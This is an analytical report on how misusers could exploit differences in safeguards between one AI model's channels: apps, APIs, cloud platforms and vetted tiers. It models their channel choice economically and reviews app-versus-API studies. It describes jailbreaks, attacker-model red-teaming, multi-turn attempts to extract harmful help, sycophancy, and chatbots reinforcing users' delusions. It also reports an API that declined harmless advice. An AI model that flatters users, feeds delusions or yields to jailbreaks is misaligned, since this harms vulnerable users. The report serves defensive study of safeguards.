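# Weakest-channel arbitrage when one AI model has uneven safeguards

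## One model, several channels, and the safeguards on each

Weakest-channel arbitrage is misuse of an AI model through whichever channel is easiest to exploit. Developers such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, sell the same model through many channels: their own apps, interfaces for programmers, the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and other companies' products. Safeguards, the measures that prevent, detect or stop misuse, differ between channels, so someone who is refused in one may get an answer in another. The benefit of guarding some channels more heavily than others depends on how often people switch and what safeguards they meet when they do.

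Strictly speaking, a model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training determines the weights, and they stay fixed until someone trains the model further. They need computers to run them and software to pass text in and out, usually along with instructions placed ahead of the user's text, filters, logs and account checks. All of this together is the system, and two systems with the same weights can behave quite differently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the pair as two configurations with identical weights. Fable, the version for general use, blocks some work in biology and cybersecurity that vetted Mythos users can do.

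One product name can also cover several models. When GPT-5 came out in 2025, ChatGPT used a program called a router to choose which GPT-5 model answered each question, and switched to smaller models once a user reached a usage limit. OpenAI's API gave developers direct access to the "thinking" models.

### The channels

A channel is a route by which people reach a model. In the familiar one, the consumer app, the developer writes the standing instructions, runs the account and sees the conversation.

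An API (application programming interface) lets a developer's software send requests to a model and receive its answers. The developer writes the instructions, and one account may carry requests from a single programmer or a million people. Safeguards can vary even among one company's products. *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI's guidance page for developers, says that the safeguards in the company's API differ from those in Codex, its coding product.

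Cloud platforms let a business use a model through the account that already holds its servers and data. The best known is Amazon Bedrock, which belongs to Amazon Web Services (AWS) and carries models from several developers. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists five places to get Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026: Anthropic's apps, its developer platform, Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. In September, OpenAI made GPT-6 Astra available through paid ChatGPT plans, its own API, Microsoft Azure and Bedrock. AWS (2026) also offers Fable 5.1 in GovCloud, its cloud region for US government work. On all these cloud platforms, customers reach the model through a second company, which may enforce its own rules. AWS, for example, reserves the right in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* to suspend a customer's access to any model on Bedrock.

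Operators are businesses that use a model to build a product, such as a bank's help desk or a legal research tool, for their own end users. The developer sees the operator's account but may know nothing about the person typing. A safety identifier, which is a code the operator attaches to each end user's requests, lets the developer tell those users apart. OpenAI may cut off the whole organisation over suspicious cybersecurity traffic if the operator sends no identifiers. With them, it can suspend just the one user, after human review and warnings.

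Trusted access programmes give vetted users a model with some safeguards removed or relaxed. OpenAI runs one for security professionals and another for biology researchers.

Unlike the other channels, fine-tuning services change the model's weights. The customer supplies examples, the developer further trains a copy of the model on them, and the customer then uses the altered copy.

### The layers of safeguard

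Refusal training makes the model itself decline harmful requests, so the behaviour sits in the weights. OpenAI tests this layer with the production safeguards switched off. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports results on a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past refusals. Attacker models had built these to defeat earlier GPT models. Astra refused 98.2 percent of those in the most severe biology category, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3 percent. The comparison favours Astra because the prompts targeted its predecessors, although half of them came from an attacker that had supplied none of Astra's training data. The stronger this layer is, the less a misuser's choice of channel matters, because the trained refusals are present in almost every channel.

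Standing instructions, or the system prompt, are text that a product's operator puts at the start of every conversation. The operator can use them to tell the model what to avoid and what tone to take, and to give it facts about the product.

Classifiers are separate AI systems that check requests or answers and can block or reroute them. OpenAI uses two tiers. A fast classifier checks whether a message involves biology or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model assesses the answer and blocks it if the risk is too high. For riskier uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity as it generates an answer. These classifiers, which OpenAI has to train separately for each model, can pause the answer while a second check determines whether it is harmful.

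Some evidence suggests that classifiers catch what refusal training misses. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that persistent expert testers in biology got past the model's own refusals, but the reasoning classifier identified the high-priority jailbreaks. A channel with the same weights and no classifier would presumably have let those answers through.

Rerouting sends a flagged request to a less capable model. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 alongside Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted for vetted users. When classifiers flagged a request to Fable 5, Anthropic sent it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 and told the user. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. They flagged requests in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Mistakenly rerouting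 a request inconveniences the user less than mistakenly refusing it, which makes it easier to set the classifiers cautiously.

Monitoring over time looks for patterns that no single request reveals. The threats OpenAI lists include a user who combines individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products to do something harmful. Anthropic raises the same worry in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* and argues that checking each exchange and then discarding it is not enough, so somebody has to store the data for a while.

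Who stores a customer's traffic depends on the channel and the model. For Fable 5.1 on Bedrock, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days and does not pass it to Anthropic. For OpenAI's proprietary models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only what a classifier has flagged. These arrangements change fast. In June 2026, customers could use Fable 5 on Bedrock only if they let Anthropic hold their prompts and outputs, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026).

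Identity checks and account bans apply to the person instead of the text. A developer can watch an account more closely, put it under stricter settings, suspend it or ban it. OpenAI acknowledges that its thresholds vary by product. Some of these measures also rely on behaviour trained into the model. OpenAI trained Astra with a second, more conservative refusal boundary, which it switches on for accounts that it rates as higher risk, using a signal that the channel has to supply.

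| Layer | Travels with the weights? | What each channel still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Yes, though fine-tuning can alter it | Nothing, except a signal where the model has learned a stricter mode |
| Standing instructions | No | Whoever runs the product must write them |
| Classifiers | No | A connection to the traffic and a rule about what to block |
| Rerouting | No | Working classifiers and a weaker model to fall back on |
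| Monitoring over time | No | Stored records, and a way to tie requests to one user |
| Identity checks and bans | No | Checks at sign-up and someone to enforce the rules |

A "no" in the table means only that somebody has to set the layer up again and may configure it differently. Developers can choose to configure it the same way everywhere. Anthropic, for example, applies one set of policies to its most capable models on every platform that offers them, and it keeps its real-time classifiers running even for customers whose data it does not retain.

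The interface can limit which safeguards OpenAI can apply. OpenAI monitors Astra for actions outside the user's instructions, which differs from detecting misuse but depends on the same records. Some API requests arrive without a lasting conversation identifier. OpenAI can still check these requests and raise an alert, but it cannot join them into one history or automatically pause the conversation.

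### A birthday banner in two channels

Two channels can diverge easily, as a harmless case shows. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) compared the standing instructions for Claude's consumer apps before and after the release of Fable 5.1 in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*. The new instructions forbid drawing well-known characters and give the example of a parent who wants a birthday banner with a very fast blue hedgehog. When Willison typed that request into the app, Claude recognised Sonic, declined, and drew a skateboarding axolotl instead.

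Anthropic's *System prompts* states that updates to the app's instructions do not apply to its API. A print shop that calls the same model from its own software therefore sends the hedgehog request without the rule about characters, so only the model's training and the shop's instructions guide its response. The model might still decline. Willison did not report trying the request through the API.

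*Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* describes an earlier test, from May 2025, that Willison also ran without bypassing anything. He asked Claude Opus 4 through the API what model it was. The reply named Claude and Anthropic but gave no version. The app's instructions supply facts about Anthropic's current models, but his bare API request included none.

### Why developers tailor safeguards

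The clearest reason for safeguards to differ between channels is that some users are children. For users it believes to be under 18, OpenAI sets stricter limits on sexual content, emotional reliance, eating disorders and age-restricted goods. ChatGPT also prompts teenagers to take breaks and gives parents some control. A clinic that treats eating disorders could hardly use the model under the same limits, and accounting software doesn't need break reminders.

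Some professional work requires looser safeguards. People who defend computer networks often have to show that a flaw is real by writing a small program that exploits it, and an attacker would want the same program. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4 percent of such tasks under standard safeguards and 92 percent under Daybreak Blue, a tier of the company's trusted access programme. A single setting for everyone would either block much of the defenders' work or leave the public less protected from attacks.

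For privacy reasons, banks, hospitals and law firms may not be free to leave some of their material with an outside company. Many want zero data retention, under which the developer keeps no requests or answers after processing. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers about its 30-day storage rule and found that many, especially in regulated industries, had difficulty with it. In response, it began introducing an option in autumn 2026 that lets customers keep the records in their own cloud storage while automated systems scan them for misuse.

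Privacy arrangements such as zero data retention remove the records needed to monitor use over time. A developer can partly compensate with other safeguards. OpenAI, for example, adds blocks on individual requests for customers with zero data retention. So it isn't always obvious which of two channels has weaker protection, and the answer may depend on whether the misuse takes one request or many.

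### When a difference becomes arbitrage

In finance, arbitrage means profiting from a gap between two markets' prices for the same thing. Here the gap is in protection. Weakest-channel arbitrage requires four conditions to hold together:

1. The channels offer similar capability.
2. Their protection against the misuse in question differs.
3. The misuser can reach the weaker channel.
4. The misuser can discover the difference.

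Weakest-channel arbitrage depends on the channels having similar capability, which is easy to take for granted because they share a model's name. A misuser has little reason to move to a lightly guarded channel that serves only a small model. Rerouting also relies on this difference in capability, since the request still gets an answer, but from a model that can do less damage.

A less protected channel helps a misuser only if the safeguard it lacks applies to what they want to do. For example, the API lacks the app's rule about cartoon characters, but that doesn't help someone planning a fraud.

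A permissive channel is weak only if attackers can easily get access to it. A trusted access programme refuses less than any consumer app, yet it may be harder to exploit, because its main safeguard is checking users before letting them in. OpenAI ties approval for Daybreak Blue to a particular person or service, a particular workspace or project, a model and a product, so knowing the model's name isn't enough to use it. The obvious way around such checks is to steal an approved customer's credentials. Some of the misuse that Anthropic saw in the months before September 2026 involved credentials stolen from business customers, which let a thief benefit from every check the real customer had passed.

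Developers also have some control over discovery. OpenAI publishes a summary of its safeguards but withholds details that could help attackers, and Anthropic publishes one version of its app's core instructions but not others. Secrecy has limits, though, because ordinary use reveals a lot about the safeguards. Anthropic tells users when it has rerouted a request, and OpenAI's API returns an error when it blocks one. Honest customers need these notices to understand the responses they get, but a misuser can also use them to compare channels by trying the same request in two places.

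## How misusers choose among channels

A misuser who has tried the same request on two channels still has to decide whether either is worth using. Economists have studied this kind of decision since *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968) treated crime as a choice in which people weigh what they would gain from an offence against what they would lose. The same reasoning gives a simple model of weakest-channel arbitrage, which can be used to work out when extra protection on one channel lowers total harm and when it mostly moves misuse elsewhere.

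### The cost of a channel

A misuser's cost on a channel has four parts:

*cost = price + effort + skill + (chance of capture × loss from capture)*

Price is the subscription or usage fee. Effort is the time it takes to get a useful answer, including time lost to refusals. Skill covers whatever the misuser must learn first or pay someone else to do. Expected loss is the chance of a loss multiplied by its size, so a one-in-ten chance of losing something worth 50 counts as 5.

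Safeguards raise one or more of these parts. Suppose an app's price is 2 points, the effort 10, the skill 3 and the expected loss 5, for a total of 20. A stricter classifier might raise the effort to 40 and the skill to 8. An identity check might raise the chance of capture from 10 to 60 percent, which would raise the expected loss from 5 to 30. With both safeguards, the total would be 80.

The misuser takes the easiest available channel and acts only if the goal is worth the effort. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2016) applies the same condition to criminals who attack for money. Their average gain, counting failures as well as successes, has to exceed all their costs, including those of finding victims and turning access into cash. Likewise, the value of an AI model's answer to a misuser depends only on what they can do with it.

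Adding up the channels gives the total harm:

*total harm = (misuses of the app × harm of each) + (misuses of the API × harm of each) + …*

### One hundred misusers and two channels

Suppose 100 would-be misusers value their goal at amounts spread evenly from 0 to 100 points, so 80 of them value it above 20 and 70 value it above 30. Misusing the app takes 20 points' worth of effort and misusing the API takes 30, so everyone prefers the app. The 80 who value the goal above 20 misuse the app, and the other 20 don't find it worth the effort.

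The developer now raises the app's cost to 80. Misuse of the app falls from 80 people to zero, because the API's cost is only 30. The 70 people who value the goal above 30 move to the API, and the other ten, who value it between 20 and 30, give up. If each misuse does one unit of harm, total harm falls from 80 to 70.

Most of the developer's effort achieved nothing, although the app's figures alone would look like a complete success. As the difficulty of misusing the app rose from 20 to 30, each point stopped one misuser. Above 30, the API was easier to misuse, so the next 50 points stopped nobody. Raising the app's difficulty beyond 80 would stop nobody either.

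### Who can switch, and how much harm they do

The result changes if some misusers can't use the API, perhaps because they can't write software. Suppose that half of the misusers, spread evenly across the range of values, can use only the app. Of these 50, 40 misuse the app when it costs 20, and 10 do when it costs 80. Of the other 50, 35 move to the API. Total misuse falls from 80 to 45, so the same safeguard prevents 35 misuses instead of 10.

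Total harm can rise if misusers switch to a channel where each misuse does more harm. A program can send thousands of requests through an API, so a fraud run that way might reach more victims than one typed into an app. Suppose an app misuse does 1 unit of harm and an API misuse does 1.5. If everyone can switch, the 70 API misuses do 105 units of harm, up from 80 before the developer acted. If only half can switch, the 10 remaining app misuses do 10 units and the 35 API misuses do 52.5, so total harm falls to 62.5.

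The table gives total harm after the app's cost rises from 20 to 80. Before the change it was 80 in every case.

| Share able to switch | API misuse equally harmful | 1.5 times as harmful | Twice as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| A quarter | 32.5 | 41.25 | 50 |
| Half | 45 | 62.5 | 80 |
| Three quarters | 57.5 | 83.75 | 110 |
| All | 70 | 105 | 140 |

When every misuser can switch channels, the extra protection backfires once an API misuse does about 14 percent more harm than an app misuse. When half can switch, it backfires only if an API misuse does more than twice as much harm as an app misuse. A developer that knows only how much misuse has left the app can't tell which row or column of the table applies to it.

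### The outside option

Misusers can also leave the developer's channels. Suppose another company's model serves the goal equally well at a cost of 50. No misuser chooses it while the API costs 30. If the developer raises the cost of every channel above 50, the 50 people who value the goal above 50 switch to the other company's model, and the rest give up. The developer then sees no misuse on its channels, although total misuse has fallen only from 80 to 50.

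The tradeoff is especially bad for the last few points of protection. Raising every channel from 49 to 51 prevents only one misuse, because 50 of the 51 people who would have misused the developer's model misuse the other company's model instead. The developer can no longer watch those 50 people or ban them.

An outside option can also reduce the protection gained when some misusers can use only one channel. In the case where half the misusers could use only the app, total misuse fell to 45. If those people can also reach the other company's app at 50, 25 of them carry on instead of 10, and the total rises to 60.

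*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much risk a developer's AI assistant adds. It measures misusers' effort in time. Experts estimate how long novices would keep at a harmful project and how their chance of success would grow as they worked. Paid testers then try to get harmful requests past the safeguards. The developer adds the time the testers need, plus a penalty for each ban they would have received, to the time the novices' project would take. The slower the project, the more novices give up before they succeed. Finally, the developer subtracts the risk that would exist if it had released no assistant.

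Without the developer's model, 50 of the hundred misusers would use the outside option. With the model at its original costs, 80 act. The model therefore adds 30 misuses, and safeguards on the developer's own channels can prevent at most those 30. Clymer and colleagues don't address switching, though. They assume that novices make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, but take longer.

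A real outside option may be worse than the model it replaces, which helps the developer. If it achieves a goal worth 100 only half the time, it is worth 50 on average, so a misuser gains nothing on average if using it costs 50. There is some sign of this on cybercrime forums. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) found users sharing jailbreaks for models that run offline, where no company can patch them, but these models were slower and generally far less useful than mainstream ones.

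Outside options also differ from person to person. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models the choice between restricting a model and letting anyone download its weights, and treats the outside option as a wait for a substitute. Sophisticated adversaries can steal weights, buy access through intermediaries or turn to a foreign release. At Commey's illustrative baseline rate, they wait about a year on average and have an 85 percent chance of finding a substitute within two years. Opportunists may have almost no chance of finding one, so restriction denies them nearly all the benefit. If Commey is right about the two groups, safeguards mainly prevent harm by opportunists, and the amount they prevent depends on how much harm opportunists would have done.

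### The weakest link

Economists call a version of this problem the weakest link. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, studied protection that a whole community shares. People's contributions usually add up, but they don't in Hirshleifer's example of a low-lying island where each resident builds a stretch of dyke. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so everyone gets only as much protection as the least careful resident provides. Hirshleifer (1985), in a correction to the paper, wrote the rule as X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is each person's contribution and X is the protection they all get.

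The first example with a hundred misusers follows this rule exactly, since the number of misuses is 100 minus the lowest cost across all channels. The lowest cost alone determines the outcome if every misuser can reach every channel and knows its cost, the channels serve the goal equally well, and a misuse does the same harm on each. Under these conditions, if an outside option has a lower cost than every channel, its cost becomes the minimum, and the developer can't raise it.

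If some people can't switch channels, the stronger channel matters too. When half can use only the app, the effective protection is half the app's cost (40) plus half the lower of the two costs (15), or 55, so 55 of the hundred people do nothing. Hirshleifer allowed for similar cases between the two extremes, in which the smallest contribution matters most but larger ones also matter.

Hirshleifer found that when people each decide how much to contribute, they fall less far short of the ideal under the weakest-link rule than when contributions add up. On the island, nobody can rely on a neighbour's higher dyke, because a low stretch floods its own builder too. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, objects that a resident could build a dyke around their own land.

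Brooks's version is closer to the position of a cloud platform. A platform with good safeguards keeps misusers off its servers whatever its competitors do, which protects its reputation. The misusers may then go to a competitor, but the platform still has good reason to spend money on safeguards, even where the public gains little from them.

When several companies sell the same model, its weakest safeguards may also be weaker, because each new platform or operator is another chance for a weak channel. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian applied Hirshleifer's rule to computer security and found that the party with the least to gain from protection, relative to its cost, sets the level for everyone. When the parties' costs differ, adding more parties makes the system less reliable.

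Some security researchers think people apply the weakest-link principle far too widely. Herley disputes a textbook rule that defenders should assume an attacker will try every possible way in. The rule can't hold for two billion internet users because there aren't enough attackers. Even with two million attackers, there would be a thousand users for each one, and most people with poor security come to no harm. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), a Microsoft Research report, adds that guessing a password from the name of someone's dog may open an occasional bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than it brought in.

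This objection is weaker for a model's main channels. There are only a handful, many people are looking for the easiest one, and a misuser who finds a gap can use it repeatedly and tell others. Small operators' products are more like Herley's internet users. There may be thousands of them, and a misuser would have to put effort into finding one that is both badly guarded and capable enough to be useful.

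### Information, habit, impulse and skill

The worked example assumes that everyone knows how hard each channel is to misuse. In *The Iterated Weakest Link*, Böhme and Moore (2010) likewise assume that attackers know the cheapest way in, exploit it until the defender fixes it, and then move on to the next. But real misusers have to learn which channel is easiest by trying them, at the risk of a ban, or by hearing from someone else. Those who don't know that the API is easier behave like those who can't use it, so if half of misusers don't know, misuse falls to 45, as before. This protection is fragile, because one widely read forum post could spread the knowledge to nearly everyone and push misuse back towards 70.

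Harder channels also matter somewhat because, in Commey's model, nobody can be sure which channel will produce a result first. If two independent channels each take two years on average, the first result comes after one year on average. Closing either channel doubles that average wait. Under the strict minimum rule, closing the harder channel would have no effect.

The defender may know less than the attacker. Böhme and Moore simulate a company that faces 25 possible threats and is moderately unsure which is easiest to carry out. The company does best to guard against 12 of them if it can invest only once, but to start with nine if it can add defences later where attacks succeed. Starting with nine lets more attacks succeed, but it raises the return on security spending from about 31 to 53 percent. An AI developer could likewise wait to see which channel misusers pick before strengthening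 it. However, the simulation counts only the company's own losses, and much of the harm from AI misuse falls on other people.

In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) argue that attackers who target large numbers of computers keep using a familiar method for as long as it is profitable, because developing a new attack takes a lot of initial work and continuing an existing one takes little. Their model predicts that these attackers will prefer simple methods, use only one weakness per software version and be slow to take up new ones. Records of two million attack signatures, collected by the security firm Symantec, fit those predictions.

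If moving to the API carries a one-off penalty of 15 points on top of the usual 30, 55 people move instead of 70. If each person plans to misuse it three times, the penalty averages 5 points per use, and 65 people move. Habit therefore holds back occasional misusers more than persistent ones.

Familiarity also matters. In *Displacement*, a review of research on whether blocked offenders go elsewhere, Hesseling notes that they are most likely to do so when the new target is familiar or resembles the old one. A model answers in a similar way through two different channels, though a developer's interface looks nothing like a chat window. This suggests that switching channels is easier than switching between two unrelated methods, at least for people who can program.

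Impulse is harder to fit into the model, because it gives each person a settled value for the goal. The criminologist Barnes describes an opposite, "hydraulic" picture, in which something close to compulsion drives offenders, so they nearly always respond to a blocked opportunity by committing another crime. In the example, all 80 would then move to the API and the safeguard would prevent nothing. The POP Center's *Step 12*, a guide for crime analysts, rejects this picture even for professional bank robbers. They have no fixed amount they must steal, and if robbery became harder, they would probably commit fewer robberies and live on less.

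Many people who misuse AI are presumably less committed than bank robbers. In early 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, made sexualised images of real people without their consent. Hughes and colleagues point out that services producing such images already existed, but anyone could use Grok without training or much effort. They see a clear difference in harm between a model like that and one that takes real work to misuse. They also suggest tracking the prices that illicit image services charge, since a rise would suggest that safeguards were working. These prices would directly measure part of the cost in this report's model of how misusers choose a channel.

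The effort needed to misuse a model through a given channel depends on the person's skill. Hughes and colleagues collected nearly 98,000 forum threads from late 2022 to December 2025, read several thousand of them, and then examined a further sample running to July 2026. By late 2024, jailbreaks for mainstream models had become hard to find and usually stopped working within days or a week. The researchers conclude that safeguards create real friction for beginners. Experienced programmers mostly wanted help with ordinary coding, which may need no jailbreak at all. For them, the app and the API may take nearly the same effort, because there is no reason for ordinary coding requests to be refused on either.

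People with the skill to switch may also be the ones who want the goal most. Suppose the 50 who can use the API are the 50 who value the goal above 50, instead of a random half. When the effort needed to misuse the app rises to 80, all of them switch to the API and everyone else gives up. That leaves 50 misuses instead of 45, all by the most determined people. If those people are also better at causing harm, counting misuses will make the safeguard look more effective than it is.

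## What tests of the same model in the app and the API have found

To look for gaps between channels, several teams in 2025 and 2026 gave the same prompts to the app and the API and compared the answers. Most found differences, but the API was not always the more permissive channel, and most of the tests can't show what caused the differences.

In an early comparison from 2024, the news site Proof News asked several models through their APIs whether climate change was a hoax. Claude replied that there were reasonable arguments on several sides, but in its own app it firmly rejected the idea. When Proof News asked through the API whether a journalist should take a bribe to bury a story about corruption, Claude at first declined to advise. Anthropic updated the API while Proof News was working on the article, and the newer version recommended against taking the bribe. Claude was more reluctant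 in the API than in the app, which made its answers worse without making anyone safer.

Anthropic and Meta told Proof News that they had added election safeguards to their chatbots but not to their APIs. The same issue came up in autumn 2026, in a test of how seven chatbots answered questions about voting logistics. The test was for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, and NPR reported the results that November in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*. About one in three of Claude's October answers was wrong or outdated, compared with 14 percent across all seven chatbots. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit says it got comparable results on the web interface. If so, missing safeguards explain little of Claude's error rate, but confirming this would require separate figures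 for the same questions on each channel.

### What can cause a gap

Besides missing filters, switching between models could explain differences between the app and the API. In 2025, OpenAI said that ChatGPT might pass sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found no indication that the API did the same.

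The app's standing instructions, which a bare API request lacks, can also change an answer's length, tone and caution.

The app and the API may run different models under one brand name. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) tested ChatGPT's free app, which served the small GPT-5.3-mini 93 percent of the time and the flagship GPT-5.5 the other 7 percent. Through the API, it tested a third model, GPT-5.3-chat. A smaller model might make the app look safer by refusing more often or by being worse at producing a useful harmful answer.

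Default settings differ too. The app controls how long the model reasons, whether it searches the web and whether it remembers earlier conversations. It also sets the temperature, which controls how much randomness there is in choosing each word. API customers can set many of these themselves.

Because of that randomness, a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. In pilot studies for *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) noticed that ChatGPT's ratings of Vladimir Putin also seemed to vary between days and between accounts. They therefore ran one prompt of each kind together, on the same account and the same day. Without similar care, researchers could mistake a difference between two accounts for a difference between two channels.

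### Sensitive questions

Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Standards*, wrote 100 statements on sensitive subjects and put each one to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 through both the app and the API. Religion, politics, hate speech, and sexuality and gender had 20 statements each, and the other 20 covered subjects such as violence, drugs and crime. The statements ranged from a question about what happened in Tiananmen Square to a request for help with killing a country's leader. The team collected 400 answers, or 200 pairs, from California in one week of October 2025. They began a new conversation for each statement in the app and gave both channels the same short instruction.

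Two of the researchers then judged together which answer in each pair was stricter, and GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 each judged the pairs separately. The instructions for the AI judges counted refusals, warnings, changes of subject and missing detail as strict. The table shows how many pairs out of 100 each judge thought had a stricter answer in one channel. The judge saw no difference in the rest.

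| Judge | Gemini: app stricter | Gemini: API stricter | ChatGPT: app stricter | ChatGPT: API stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that the apps are consistently more conservative, and all the judges' ratings differed in that direction. But the size of the gap depends almost entirely on the judge, and only Claude Haiku's ratings showed a large one. The researchers' own ratings differed by only two statements in 100 for each model, which could easily be chance. GPT-4o's split of 18 to 9 for Gemini is also weak evidence, because a split at least that uneven would turn up about one time in eight if the two channels were equally strict.

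GPT-4o judged the app's answer stricter than the API's in 18 percent of pairs. The paper's abstract describes this result as app answers being "moderated 18% of the time", which can mislead.

The judges also disagreed about individual pairs. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two judges, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers and the AI judges had kappas between 0.04 and 0.24 on which answer was stricter. Claude Haiku reached the same verdict as the researchers on only 14 percent of the ChatGPT pairs. The kappa between the two AI judges was only 0.28 on Gemini and 0.17 on ChatGPT. In just over half of the sharpest disagreements, an answer combined real information with warnings, and the judges differed over whether the warnings made it strict.

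In a separate measurement, the team used a classifier it had trained earlier to label each answer as moderated or unmoderated, without comparing it with another. The classifier labelled 82 percent of the app answers and 58 percent of the API answers as moderated. The difference comes entirely from ChatGPT, where the figures were 86 percent for the app and 26 percent for the API. For Gemini, the API was stricter, at 89 percent compared with 78 percent for the app.

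Gemini's API was also stricter than its app, as judged by GPT-4o, on the group of statements that included violence, drugs and crime. This group was the closest to misuse, but it had only 20 statements. The researchers had planned to use Gemini as a judge too, but its API blocked every attempt, citing safety.

Answer length may explain some of what the judges saw. ChatGPT's app answers were about twice as long as its API answers, which left more room for warnings, while Gemini's app answers were shorter. The study collected only one answer per statement from each channel, so it can't show how often repeated answers from the same channel would have differed.

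### Unhealthy conversations

Kirgis and colleagues studied a different risk, that a chatbot will feed a user's delusions. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, 14 for each combination of model and channel. Another AI model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who might open with a theory about weather control or show early signs of mania. For the app conversations, research assistants copied its messages into ChatGPT by hand. The API conversations used versions that OpenAI provides for testing the models used in ChatGPT.

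Two research assistants graded every reply. They scored harmful behaviours, such as flattery, escalation and support for a delusion, and helpful ones, such as disagreeing with the user or suggesting outside help. Each instance counted for 1 to 3 points, depending on its strength.

| Average points per turn | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, app | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful behaviour | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
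| Helpful behaviour | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |

GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API, where its score for suggesting outside help was about one-fortieth of its score in the app. GPT-5 behaved slightly better through the API. With only 14 conversations in each group, the GPT-5 differences could be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the much larger GPT-4o gap. GPT-4o encouraged delusions more through the API in the early turns, but after turn 15 it did so about equally in both channels.

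Changes over time mattered even more. In August 2025, soon after GPT-5's release, the creator of the original benchmark ran the same 14 openings through the same API version of GPT-5 and found that harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour by about ten to one. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test in October, helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour by a similar margin. A team that tested the API in August and the app in October could have mistaken this change for a difference between channels.

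Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) also found better behaviour through the API when they compared seven systems from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. One test used posts from a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Each post had a second version that reversed the blame, and a sycophantic model would side with the writer both times. Six of the seven systems were less sycophantic through the API. The largest gap was 28 percentage points, for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.3 Instant was slightly less sycophantic in the app.

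In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models psychological questionnaires in Russian and, for seven of them, compared answers from the app and the API. The API answers showed less hostility, which surprised the researchers, who thought apps might have stronger safety restrictions.

That comparison is weak evidence about the channels themselves. Fifteen volunteers collected the app answers through their own accounts, in apps that can remember past conversations, and the questionnaire instructions differed from those in the API test. The models' answers also correlated with the volunteers' own, especially on hostility, so the volunteers' chat histories may account for part of the difference.

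### Attempts to get harmful help

Steel and colleagues at McGill University came closest to testing misuse. Their audit, published in June 2026, followed the categories of harm in a Canadian online safety bill. An attacker model had up to 20 turns to get each system to help with one of ten harmful goals, in English or French. The goals included encouraging a child to self-harm, stirring up hatred against a minority, planning a violent attack and making sexual images of a real person without consent.

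A second AI model judged whether each reply was a refusal and, if not, how convincing and specific it was. An attempt counted as a success only if the reply scored highly on both. Each figure in the table is based on about 60 attempts, except for the Claude app figures, which are based on about 30 in each language.

| Product | Success through the API | Success in the app | Same model in both? |
|---|---|---|---|
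| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% | No |
| Gemini | 62% | 67% | Only some of the time |
| Claude | 2% | 10% in English, 3% in French | Yes, by name |

Of these tests, ChatGPT's gave the clearest sign of a more permissive API, but its app and API ran different models. Steel and colleagues say they can't tell whether the app's safeguards or its model made the difference. Gemini's gap amounts to about three attempts in 60. The Claude comparison is the cleanest because both channels ran Haiku 4.5. The Claude app did slightly worse than the API, and all of its failures involved help with making sexual images without consent.

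For these kinds of harm, the differences between companies were much larger than the differences between channels of the same model. An attacker who gave up on Claude's app and moved to Claude's API would have gained nothing, while one who moved to Gemini's app would have succeeded about two-thirds of the time.

Chance affected results most for the weaker systems. Steel and colleagues repeated each test up to three times. The same attack both succeeded and failed across repeats in 35 percent of cases for ChatGPT, 50 percent for Gemini and 5 percent for Claude.

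Model updates also greatly changed the results for particular harms. When Google replaced one Gemini model with another during the audit, the overall success rate through the API rose only from 58 to 62 percent. But successful attempts to get self-harm content fell from 10 in 12 to 4 in 12, while successful attempts to get bullying messages rose from 1 in 6 to 6 in 6.

### Which causes the tests can separate

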